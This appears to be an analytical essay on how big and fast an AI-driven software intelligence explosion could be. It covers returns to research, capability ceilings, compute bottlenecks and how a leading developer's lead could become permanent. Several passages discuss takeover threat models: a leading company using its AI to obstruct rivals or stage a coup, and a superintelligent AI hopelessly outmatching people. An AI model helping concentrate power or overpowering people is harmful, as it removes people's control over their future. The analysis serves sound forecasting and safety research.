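Here the height of the ceiling affects growth from the beginning, unlike in the S-shaped curves discussed earlier, where growth towards a high ceiling looks almost the same at first as growth towards a low one. Because r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, it falls more slowly when the ceiling is further away. Progress then accelerates for longer, reaches a higher speed and levels off at a higher level.

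How much this matters depends on the returns. The table compares the median r with one twice as high, keeping the other inputs at their medians. Peak speed is relative to the recent pace of software progress.

| Distance to the ceiling | Peak speed, r = 1.2 | First year's progress, r = 1.2 | Peak speed, r = 2.4 | First year's progress, r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 9 times | 3.4 years | 75 times | 5.8 years |
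| 11 years | 11 times | 4.4 years | 460 times | 10.3 years |
| 16 years | 12 times | 5.2 years | 2,900 times | 14.7 years |

The height of the ceiling matters most if returns are high. With median returns, moving the ceiling from 6 years of progress away to 16 adds less than two years of progress in the first year. With double those returns, it adds nearly nine, because AI gets most of the way to either ceiling within the year.

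The distance to the ceiling is also the input with the weakest support. Davidson posted the paper on the forum LessWrong as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. One reader asked why "fundamental improvements" on the brain's way of learning should raise efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30, and not 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded" and that the range should probably have been much wider.

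Another reader noticed that the possible improvements listed in the paper added up to a higher limit than it had stated. Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the range raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress within a year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The forecast of a moderately large explosion is therefore fairly robust to mistakes about the ceiling, but the forecast that a huge one is unlikely depends more on getting the ceiling right.

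Davidson argues against the most extreme outcomes without relying on knowing where the ceiling is. Ten years of progress would need about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, which is more than many technologies have achieved in their whole history. Even if r starts above 1, he thinks it has a good chance of falling below 1 along the way. This is reasonable, but computing has a history of such gains. The LessWrong reader pointed out that transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

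### How returns fall on the way up

Davidson and Houlden assumed for simplicity, without evidence, that r falls in a straight line, and they say this could be too aggressive or too conservative. The shape of the decline makes a big difference. If r stays at 1.2 for the first 80 of the 88 doublings and only then collapses, progress speeds up almost all the way to the ceiling, and those 80 doublings, worth ten years of progress, take only about ten months. If r instead drops to 0.8 immediately and stays there, the first year brings only 2.4 years of progress. Both runs have the same ceiling, initial speed-up and r on the first day, so knowing today's returns and the ceiling exactly would not be enough to say how big the explosion would be.

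Training may also be too slow for the shortest doublings. At 2,900 times the recent pace, software would double about every 45 minutes, but training a new model takes months. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant in which training has to speed up too. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the AIs use one doubling of software to halve the length of training runs, which leaves less for improving ability. This changed none of the four probabilities by more than about two percentage points. But the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. Ord expects that most slow steps in AI development can't. If training runs can't, the fastest simulated runs are impossible, although the median one, whose shortest doubling takes more than a week, might be largely unaffected.

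### Easy gains that earlier AI may have used up

AI will take over research gradually. Davidson and Houlden suggest that if full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast. Those systems would have found many of the easiest improvements before the simulation starts, leaving lower returns and a nearer ceiling. The explosion from that point would be smaller than the model predicts, because some of the gains would already have been made.

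They allowed for this roughly when they chose the inputs. They also built a version in which AI's contribution starts as a 10% boost and grows to its full size over five years. Because this version includes the earlier gains directly, they removed the rough adjustments, and a very large explosion became more likely. This confused one reader, who had expected the reverse. The gradual build-up alone slows the explosion, but Davidson explained that removing the adjustments had a bigger effect. Both methods are meant to account for the same thing, so the gap between them is a fair indication of how uncertain the results are.

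### Experiments, data and cleverer researchers

The model assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, with an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 1. With Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7, the first jump in labour would still give a speed-up within Davidson and Houlden's range. But if the stock of chips stayed fixed, that jump would provide most of the speed-up that extra labour could ever add.

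Adding chips would make the explosion quicker but, according to Davidson, not much bigger. A reader objected that the stock of chips would probably grow two- to fourfold a year during an explosion, and that this was a serious omission. Davidson replied that tripling the stock might compress ten years of progress into six months instead of twelve, but that total progress after twelve months might still be only about 11 years' worth, because progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

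"Software" in the model also includes the data that companies use to train AI. Much of the progress before 2025 came from training ever larger models on text already on the internet, and adding AI researchers would not uncover another source of that size. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, and a weakness of most thinking about the intelligence explosion. He expects AIs to have to produce their own data, for example by building practice environments. Such data could work better than it sounds, because internet text is poorly suited to teaching many practical skills, but the model cannot represent the difference between the two kinds of data.

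Treating greater ability as equivalent to extra copies is questionable too, because some ideas may be beyond any number of ordinary researchers. Davidson accepts this but argues that the equivalence only has to hold for small steps in ability. If a slightly better researcher is worth three ordinary ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, then making all the researchers slightly better also makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further step up in ability has the same effect, however far above the human range.

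Above the human level, returns might be higher than that, since the first mind to reach a new level could easily find ideas that everyone before it had missed. But when readers raised the question, Davidson checked his figures and found that he might have given cleverness too much weight. In the model, ten times the effective compute made researchers' progress four times as fast, while a calculation from other estimates gave only 2.2 times. A lower figure would reduce r, and with it the chance of a large explosion.

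### What smooth trends leave out

All these runs assume that software keeps improving along a smooth path. Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibilities that very capable AI discovers a radically new way of building AI, and that the current way stops working soon after AI takes over the research. They think the model therefore underestimates the chance of both very large and very small explosions.

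A new approach could also make the ceiling hard to define. The estimate of 6 to 16 years for how much software could improve assumes that capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have so far. An AI that found a much better architecture might become more capable without more effective compute, and the model would not measure that gain. Davidson and Houlden think this is a more likely route to thirty years of progress in one year than thirty orders of magnitude of ordinary efficiency gains.

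### The faster forecast in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a faster explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes about a year to go from automating all coding to being much better than the best people at every mental task. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that this amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of anything faster.

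The forecasters have since moved towards the middle view. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a revised simulation, has a slower median and gives a 38% chance of an explosion as fast as the original median. It differs from Davidson and Houlden's approach mainly in letting the stock of chips grow and in concentrating on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improvements in taste alone are not enough to make progress accelerate. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the one before, although doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

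In an interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and a one in five chance that it would take more than about ten. In a later 2026 update, AI Futures Project added the time needed to train each new model, which slowed the simulated explosion somewhat further. The group also compared its original scenario with events since, and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. This is fairly good evidence about the approach to full automation, but it can't test the forecast of what happens afterwards.

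## The view that the height of the ceiling matters a great deal

The exact height of the ceiling could matter a great deal, because there may be several AIs and several ceilings, and the result of an explosion may last for billions of years. Two explosions that look the same to the people living through them could then lead to very different futures. People who think the exact height hardly matters usually have in mind a single AI, a single ceiling and the people whom that AI has overtaken.

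### Six places where an explosion could stop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that started heavily against it, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
- Resources. Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. If an AI that drew on the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that drew on a single star, reaching that higher level would take a very long time.
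- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- Training data. The available data may leave out a great deal, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context.
- The starting system. Some limitation in the AI that begins the process may stall it before it reaches any of the other limits.

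Only the limits of intelligence itself are the same for every AI. If gaps in the data or a flaw in the starting system stop the growth, one company's AI could level off at a thousand times its starting ability while another's reaches a billion times. Ord leaves open whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level.

The level could also differ between abilities. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields without such checks, so that even unlimited effective compute might not make AI better than people at everything.

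On this view, it is a mistake to assume that an AI would come out of an intelligence explosion knowing everything and reasoning perfectly. Even perfect reasoning has limits. For example, a perfect chess player who started without a queen would normally lose to a grandmaster. An AI that stopped improving before that point, because of gaps in its data, might be far better than people at designing chips but still misjudge how a particular government or factory works. People would then have some chance of noticing its mistakes, or of exploiting them if it were hostile. It would also be risky to hand it important decisions on the assumption that it couldn't be wrong.

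Researchers can test part of this now. If AI systems with different designs and training data level off at the same score on some ability, they have probably reached a shared limit. If they level off at different scores, at least some of the limits are specific to individual systems. The test has to be hard enough, though, because systems that answer every question correctly will all get the same score whatever their limits are.

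### A six-month lead

Suppose two developers each have an AI whose ability doubles every month, and one of them started six months before the other. The leader is six doublings ahead, so its AI is 64 times as able as its rival's, and remains so for as long as both keep doubling.

Now suppose both AIs have the same ceiling, a billion times their starting level. The leader reaches it after about 30 months and stops. The rival keeps doubling every month, so the lead falls to 32-fold after one month, 16-fold after two, and disappears after six. With a real ceiling, the leader would slow down gradually, so its lead would start to shrink a little earlier and disappear more slowly.

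| Shared ceiling | Leader reaches it | Lead at that point | Rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold | Month 10 | 64-fold | Month 16 |
| Million-fold | Month 20 | 64-fold | Month 26 |
| Billion-fold | Month 30 | 64-fold | Month 36 |
| Billion-billion-fold | Month 60 | 64-fold | Month 66 |

If growth accelerates, a higher ceiling makes the lead bigger, whereas with steady doubling it only makes the lead last longer. Suppose the growth equation has s = 2 and the same starting point as before, so that ability would pass every level within a year, and the rival is one month behind. When the rival starts, the leader is only 9% ahead. When the leader has improved a thousand-fold, it is 84 times as able as the rival, and when it has improved a billion-fold, it is 83 million times as able. The rival still reaches any given level only a month after the leader, so the height of the ceiling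 determines how large the lead becomes during that month. A floor on the generation time would keep the gap smaller than this, but Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and one a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

If the sceptics are right and growth is slower than exponential, leads shrink even without a ceiling. With s at 1/2, a developer with a six-month lead has an AI 56% more able than its rival's when the rival starts, but only 9% more able nine and a half years later.

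Different ceilings can make a lead permanent or reverse it. If the rival's AI can only reach an eighth of the leader's final level, perhaps because its data are worse, it stays eight times behind forever. But if the leader stops at a billion-fold improvement and the rival's design allows a trillion-fold, the rival draws level in month 36 and is a thousand times ahead ten months later. Being first is then worth very little, unless the leader uses its six-month lead to obstruct the rival.

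### Whether followers can copy the leader

The rival in this example has to make every improvement itself, but real rivals can copy the leader. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the models in between. This only works if competitors can use GPT-8 for training, and Whitfill doubts that a company could easily stop them, legally or technically, once it had released the model. A company could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

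There is some evidence that followers catch up today. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 12 AI developers improved more in the categories where they lagged furthest behind the frontier, with an estimated coefficient of 0.48 relating the gap to later improvement. The pattern remained after controlling for the models' overall strength. Part of the pattern could be chance, since a model that does unusually badly in one category will probably do better next time. The data also come from a period when people did much of the catching up and the leaders were not moving at machine speed.

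In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's economic output. If economic growth keeps accelerating, larger economies grow faster and their share keeps rising. The leader would need to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that the other countries would copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

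In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* replied that copying happens at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and copying should be easier than inventing because it starts with more clues.

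Much then depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would be worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which he compared to having a thousand times as many researchers who also thought four times as fast and were much cleverer. He accepted that copying might well be too slow to close such a lead. But he pointed out that once the software explosion ended, the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry took many more years, they might still have time to catch up.

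### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

The commenter agreed that followers would catch up eventually if the leader left them alone, but didn't expect it to. A company that knew a rival would match its AI in six months would have every reason to slow that rival down, and could use its far more advanced AI to do so. It might not even need sabotage. It could, for example, persuade the government to pool every developer's chips in a single national project, supposedly to beat China, with the company's own AIs running most of it.

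A leader could also use the time to build up physical capital. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of such capital. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of robots, factories and other physical capital and has nine months before anyone matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion and the company overtakes the rest of the world. If each doubling takes two months, it reaches only about $23 trillion. If each takes a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects when AI first matches people at most work, it reaches $1.7 trillion.

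He later decided that the clock should start when the software explosion ends, because only then do rivals begin to catch up. By then the company would have much more capable AI to design its robots, so he raised his estimate of its chances, though he still thought it would probably fail. The software ceiling matters here because it limits how good those robot designs can be.

Davidson's clearest example of a lead becoming permanent involves space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose one country is far ahead in technology and produces 90% of the world's output. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's energy while it is still ahead, the others can match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy between them. A shared ceiling on technology therefore makes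 leads temporary only if the leader can't take something while ahead that others can't copy.

Similar questions arise on a smaller scale. RAND, the American research organisation, calls a lead in AI a "decisive economic advantage" when the leader's AI, its use of that AI and the money it reinvests widen the lead over time, so that followers can no longer catch up through market competition or policy changes.

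Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected in an exchange with Davidson that economic size doesn't give a country control over others that have nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson called this an oversight in his piece, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a large technological one, which would probably at some point let the leader destroy its opponents' ability to strike back. This is speculative, and nobody knows how advanced the technology would have to be. If it would have to be very advanced, an intelligence explosion could end nuclear deterrence only if its ceiling were high.

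### How the type of explosion affects who holds power

The source of the growth also affects who controls it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions driven by better software alone, by better software and chip designs, and by both plus robots that build more chip factories.

| What drives the explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
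|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip industry | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Chip and algorithm owners, the chip industry and much of the rest of industry | United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Low |

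They think a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, if it were big enough for the leader to pull far ahead. The company's leaders could then use its AI to stage a coup. An explosion that needs new factories would spread power much more widely, because no single company owns the mines, power stations and machine makers it depends on.

The length of each loop has a similar effect. Training a new model takes about three months, so a rival six months behind in software is about two training runs behind. Building a chip factory takes years, so a rival that starts six months late will have built most of its factory by the time the leader's opens.

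A low software ceiling would limit how much power the leading company could gain by itself. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousand-fold gain in effective compute, and further progress must wait for better chips and more factories. The leader would then need the cooperation of companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter thought the leader might buy ASML, or hire away its employees and suppliers. Davidson expected that copying ASML's machines would still take many months, which might be as long as the lead lasted.

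### Technological maturity and the long run

The longest-term reason to care about the ceiling comes from Bostrom's idea of technological maturity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines it as having capabilities that give close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. He argues that permanently failing to reach it would be an enormous loss even if nobody died, and he classes this failure as an existential catastrophe, his term for extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, progress might level off a little above today's technology because a stable world government blocked further change. A leading AI company that froze its rivals' research to protect its position could have a similar effect.

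Mature technology would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and it would bring far more of both within reach. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. If civilisation spread through the reachable universe and most minds ran on computers, his lower estimate is the equivalent of 10⁵² lives, which is 10³⁶ times as many.

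Not all of this difference depends on how intelligent AI becomes. Once an AI can build probes that travel to other stars and copy themselves, more intelligence doesn't let it reach more stars, so the ceiling affects reach only if it is too low for such probes. But each gain in efficiency counts, because a civilisation that halves the energy it needs for each life can support twice as many lives, however advanced it already is. This assumes that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable.

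Philosophers disagree about that last condition. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare views on which the greatest achievable value rises in proportion to resources with views on which it levels off. If it levels off, a good society around one star might, for example, achieve half of all possible value, and n such societies n/(n + 1) of it. Societies around all of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe would then achieve only about twice as much value as the first, compared with about 10²² times as much if value rose in proportion to resources.

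| Star systems in use | Share of the greatest achievable value, if in proportion to resources | Share if value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One part in 10²² | 50% |
| 10 | One part in 10²¹ | 91% |
| 1,000 | One part in 10¹⁹ | 99.9% |
| One galaxy | One part in 20 billion | Almost 100% |
| All within reach | 100% | Almost 100% |

If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society that filled our galaxy would have achieved only a tiny fraction of the value possible, and the final tenfold increase in resources would add nine times as much value as everything before it. If value instead levels off as resources grow, a civilisation could get nearly all of it from nearby resources and stop there with little loss.

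The main argument against proportional value is that it seems fanatical. It implies that a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is far better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system. Most people would find that very hard to accept.

Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think that most views with an upper limit behave like proportional ones. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly, and over such a small range the curve is almost straight. In the same way, a second extra pound is worth almost exactly as much to a billionaire as the first, even though each pound matters less to the rich.

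Value levels off in practice only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is fairly low. Even then, the standard is demanding on a view that adds up good and bad things separately. With the formula above applied to both, a universe full of good societies but with one star system's worth of suffering scores about 50%, no better than a single good society with no suffering. With ten star systems' worth, it scores 9%. On this view, a higher ceiling could make things worse, since a larger civilisation has more places for something to go wrong.

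Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a future's vast amounts of good and bad cancel out exactly, making it no better than extinction. Adding one good society around one star would then turn it into a mostly great future, which seems very odd. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that value probably doesn't level off in a way that makes great futures easy to reach, though they are cautious about how to weigh moral theories against one another.

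Their argument also shows why a high ceiling isn't enough. On the proportional view, a near-best future has to use nearly all available resources for something very close to the best possible purpose. If an AI's purpose is worth 1% of the best one, it achieves 1% of what was possible, even if it reaches the highest ceiling and all the stars.

### The reply about the danger to people

People who think the height of the ceiling is unimportant can accept much of this and still answer that it concerns contests among superintelligences, or the distant future, and doesn't change the first danger that people face. In the six-month example, when the leader's AI is a million times as able as it was at the start, its rival's is about 16,000 times as able. If both started at the human level, either would hopelessly outmatch people. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the researcher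 Ernest Davis, observes that human power is limited in important ways and still gives people a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. An AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful to have the same advantage over people.

This reply is convincing for ceilings far above the human level but weaker for the lower ceilings on Ord's list, because a limitation in the starting system or the data might stop an AI before it could overpower anyone, or leave it with weaknesses that people could exploit. Rivalry might also help people if several developers reached the same level and kept one another in check, but it might not. The commenter on LessWrong pointed out that European nations and trading companies competed with one another as they built factories, mines and railways across Africa, Asia and the Americas, and the people there still did not get most of the gains.

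For anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning about the long run, a higher ceiling makes losing to AI worse, but not more likely. It may not change their first priority, which would be preventing catastrophe whether the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². The lower figure is Bostrom's most conservative estimate and leaves out space and digital minds. Even on that estimate, he calculates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

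## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

Sceptics and believers mostly agree that AI research gets harder over time. They disagree about whether it gets harder faster than AI can add researchers, which depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most published estimates put r a little above 1, but their ranges usually extend well below it. Nearly all of them also use data from years when AI companies were buying far more chips, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would happen without that increase.

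### How researchers measure r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain r with an imaginary example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. In this case, r is 0.63. If the number rises only by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Here r is 1.7. If the number doubles each time, r is 1.

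AI does not yet do all AI research on its own, so estimates of r rely on past research by people. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the computing needed to get a fixed result halves every eight months, while the number of researchers doubles every year. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5.

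Both growth rates are hard to measure. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about eight months. OpenAI's rougher figures for game-playing systems were four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. To measure effort, researchers usually count either the employees of AI companies or the people who publish papers in a field, and they weight every researcher equally.

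Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's central estimates of r for five kinds of software:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but even there the range is 0.8 to 2.4. They also tried a much cruder check on algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of about 4, though they advise taking the figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

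Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made further estimates of r in 2025, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published in each field. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models, the area closest to the systems that would do the research, was 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. This is the best evidence so far that r has been above 1, because the whole range is above that threshold.

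Chan and colleagues calculated what such returns would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. If software started out doubling every four and a half months, as it has recently, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

That calculation needs λ and β separately as well as their ratio, and it uses averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 is suspicious, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If we keep the same r but set λ to 0.6, a more typical value, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

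### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

The median of 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation comes from the image-recognition figure, after five adjustments.

| Step | r after this step | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 | Data, with a wide range |
| Count gains in ability as well as cost (× 2) | 2.8 | Weak data pointing to 1.7 or 2.5 |
| Count improvements made after the main training (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
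| Remove the growth in chips for experiments (× 0.75) | 3 | Judgement |
| Remove gains from working at ever larger scales (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured rates, and a judgement about why they differ |
| Allow for returns falling by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 | A guess about the ceiling |

The first adjustment is needed because a company that can train AI twice as efficiently can use the savings to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimated how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as the gain in ability from doubling effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7, and studies of how productivity varies among people suggested 2.5. They gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. The next adjustment accounts for techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which the image-recognition data leave out.

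The downward steps are meant to correct for the growth in computing power. Past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. They could also look for methods that work only at scales nobody had tried before, and each new scale brought more easy discoveries. To estimate this second effect, Davidson and Houlden compared Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16-month one. They think OpenAI's method excludes the gains from larger scale. That may be right, but the two estimates also cover different years, which could explain some of the gap.

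For the last step, they assumed that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls evenly to zero on the way there. Each order of magnitude of progress then lowers r by 0.17. At one order of magnitude every two years, r would fall by about 0.5 by 2030. This correction is reasonable, but its size depends on the distance to the ceiling, the number Davidson trusts least.

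Only the starting point is a direct measurement of r, and most of the adjustments to it are educated guesses. The final figure is close to the original 1.4 because upward adjustments of nearly threefold happen to cancel slightly larger downward ones. Small changes can move it across the threshold. If we use the 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments in the first adjustment and leave the rest alone, the result is 1.0. With the 2.5 from the productivity studies it is 1.5, and without the allowance for improvements after training it is 0.8. The uncertainty in the image-recognition data alone would give the final figure a range of about 0.7 to 2.1.

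Eth and Davidson had used a similar approach a few months earlier, with fewer calculations. Their best guess was that r is currently between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 assuming the stock of chips stays fixed.

The value of r also affects how soon a very large gain arrives. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 11 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and r then stays constant. Thirty doublings, or a billion-fold improvement in their measure of software, would take about seven months if r is 1.2, a little over two years if it is 0.8, and almost seventy years if it is 0.5.

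### Whether thinking can replace experiments

All these estimates treat r as a property of ideas and the people who look for them. Erdil and Barnett objected that the loop would stall if extra thinking couldn't replace missing experiments, but they had to rely on an estimate from manufacturing for how well one replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution at AI companies.

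The study uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing used for training and research. The method assumes that each company does its research as cheaply as it can. If companies use far more computing per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages, computing and staff can easily replace each other. If companies keep the same ratio of computing to staff whatever the prices, neither can replace the other.

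Whitfill and Wu ran this calculation in two ways. The simpler version counts all research computing equally, however big the experiments are. In this version, labour and computing are very good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This means that if the price of computing halved relative to wages, companies would use six times as much of it per employee.

The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest training runs, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

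Companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Whether this suggests that computing can replace researchers depends on how its price is measured. A given amount of computing became much cheaper over the period, so companies seem to have switched to it, as they would if it were a good substitute for people. But the biggest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive, and spending a larger share of the budget on something as its price rises suggests that companies can't do without it.

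How much extra research labour speeds up AI progress depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In the formula that Davidson used to reconstruct Erdil and Barnett's argument, a thousand-fold increase in research labour on a fixed stock of chips doesn't speed up progress at all if the elasticity is zero, makes it about five times as fast if the elasticity is 0.7, and makes it about 330 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.58.

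Whitfill and Wu also worked out the condition for explosive growth in each case. The last column of the table applies these conditions to Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, in which λ is 0.6, β is 0.25 and labour accounts for half of research.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With Davidson and Houlden's medians |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β | Met easily, since r is 2.4 |
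| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's share is greater than β | Met narrowly, since r is 1.2 |
| Below 1 | β is below zero | Not met |

When the elasticity is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The figures for research computing are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the version that counts large experiments, because a fixed ratio implies that the number each company could run never changed. It also puts training computing on both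 sides of the equation, which may account for much of the result. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and websites. But if the simpler version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its answer, and it changed it completely.

The size of the experiments may matter more than the elasticity. Davidson argued that if a useful experiment stays the same size as AI improves, more efficient software lets a company run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Both inputs grow together, so it no longer matters how well one replaces the other, and an explosion again requires only that λ is greater than β. If experiments have to grow with the biggest training runs, better software doesn't help, because it raises the power of both equally.

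The evidence is mixed on how much small experiments reveal about large training runs. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, which suggests that small experiments can be very informative. But Chan and colleagues point out that some of the most important advances look unimpressive at a small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones, so researchers limited to small runs might have passed it over.

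### Two returns, both of which have to be high enough

Tadepalli approaches the problem from the labour side. In his model, AI's efficiency and capability have separate returns, and an explosion needs both returns to be above 1. His October 2026 paper estimates them from recent data.

The efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which is nearly the same rate. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four sources that disagree a good deal, with half the weight on the first and the rest split equally among the other three. The last column shows the returns using each source alone.

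| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. This suggests that Davidson and Houlden were right to make a large deduction for scale, and that theirs may have been too small. It doesn't prove that returns would collapse if the stock of chips stopped growing, since there may be plenty left to find at the present scale.

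What we count as research effort matters just as much. If we include computing for experiments, effort has grown faster and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. If we count research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number has grown by only about 23% a year, the returns rise above 4.

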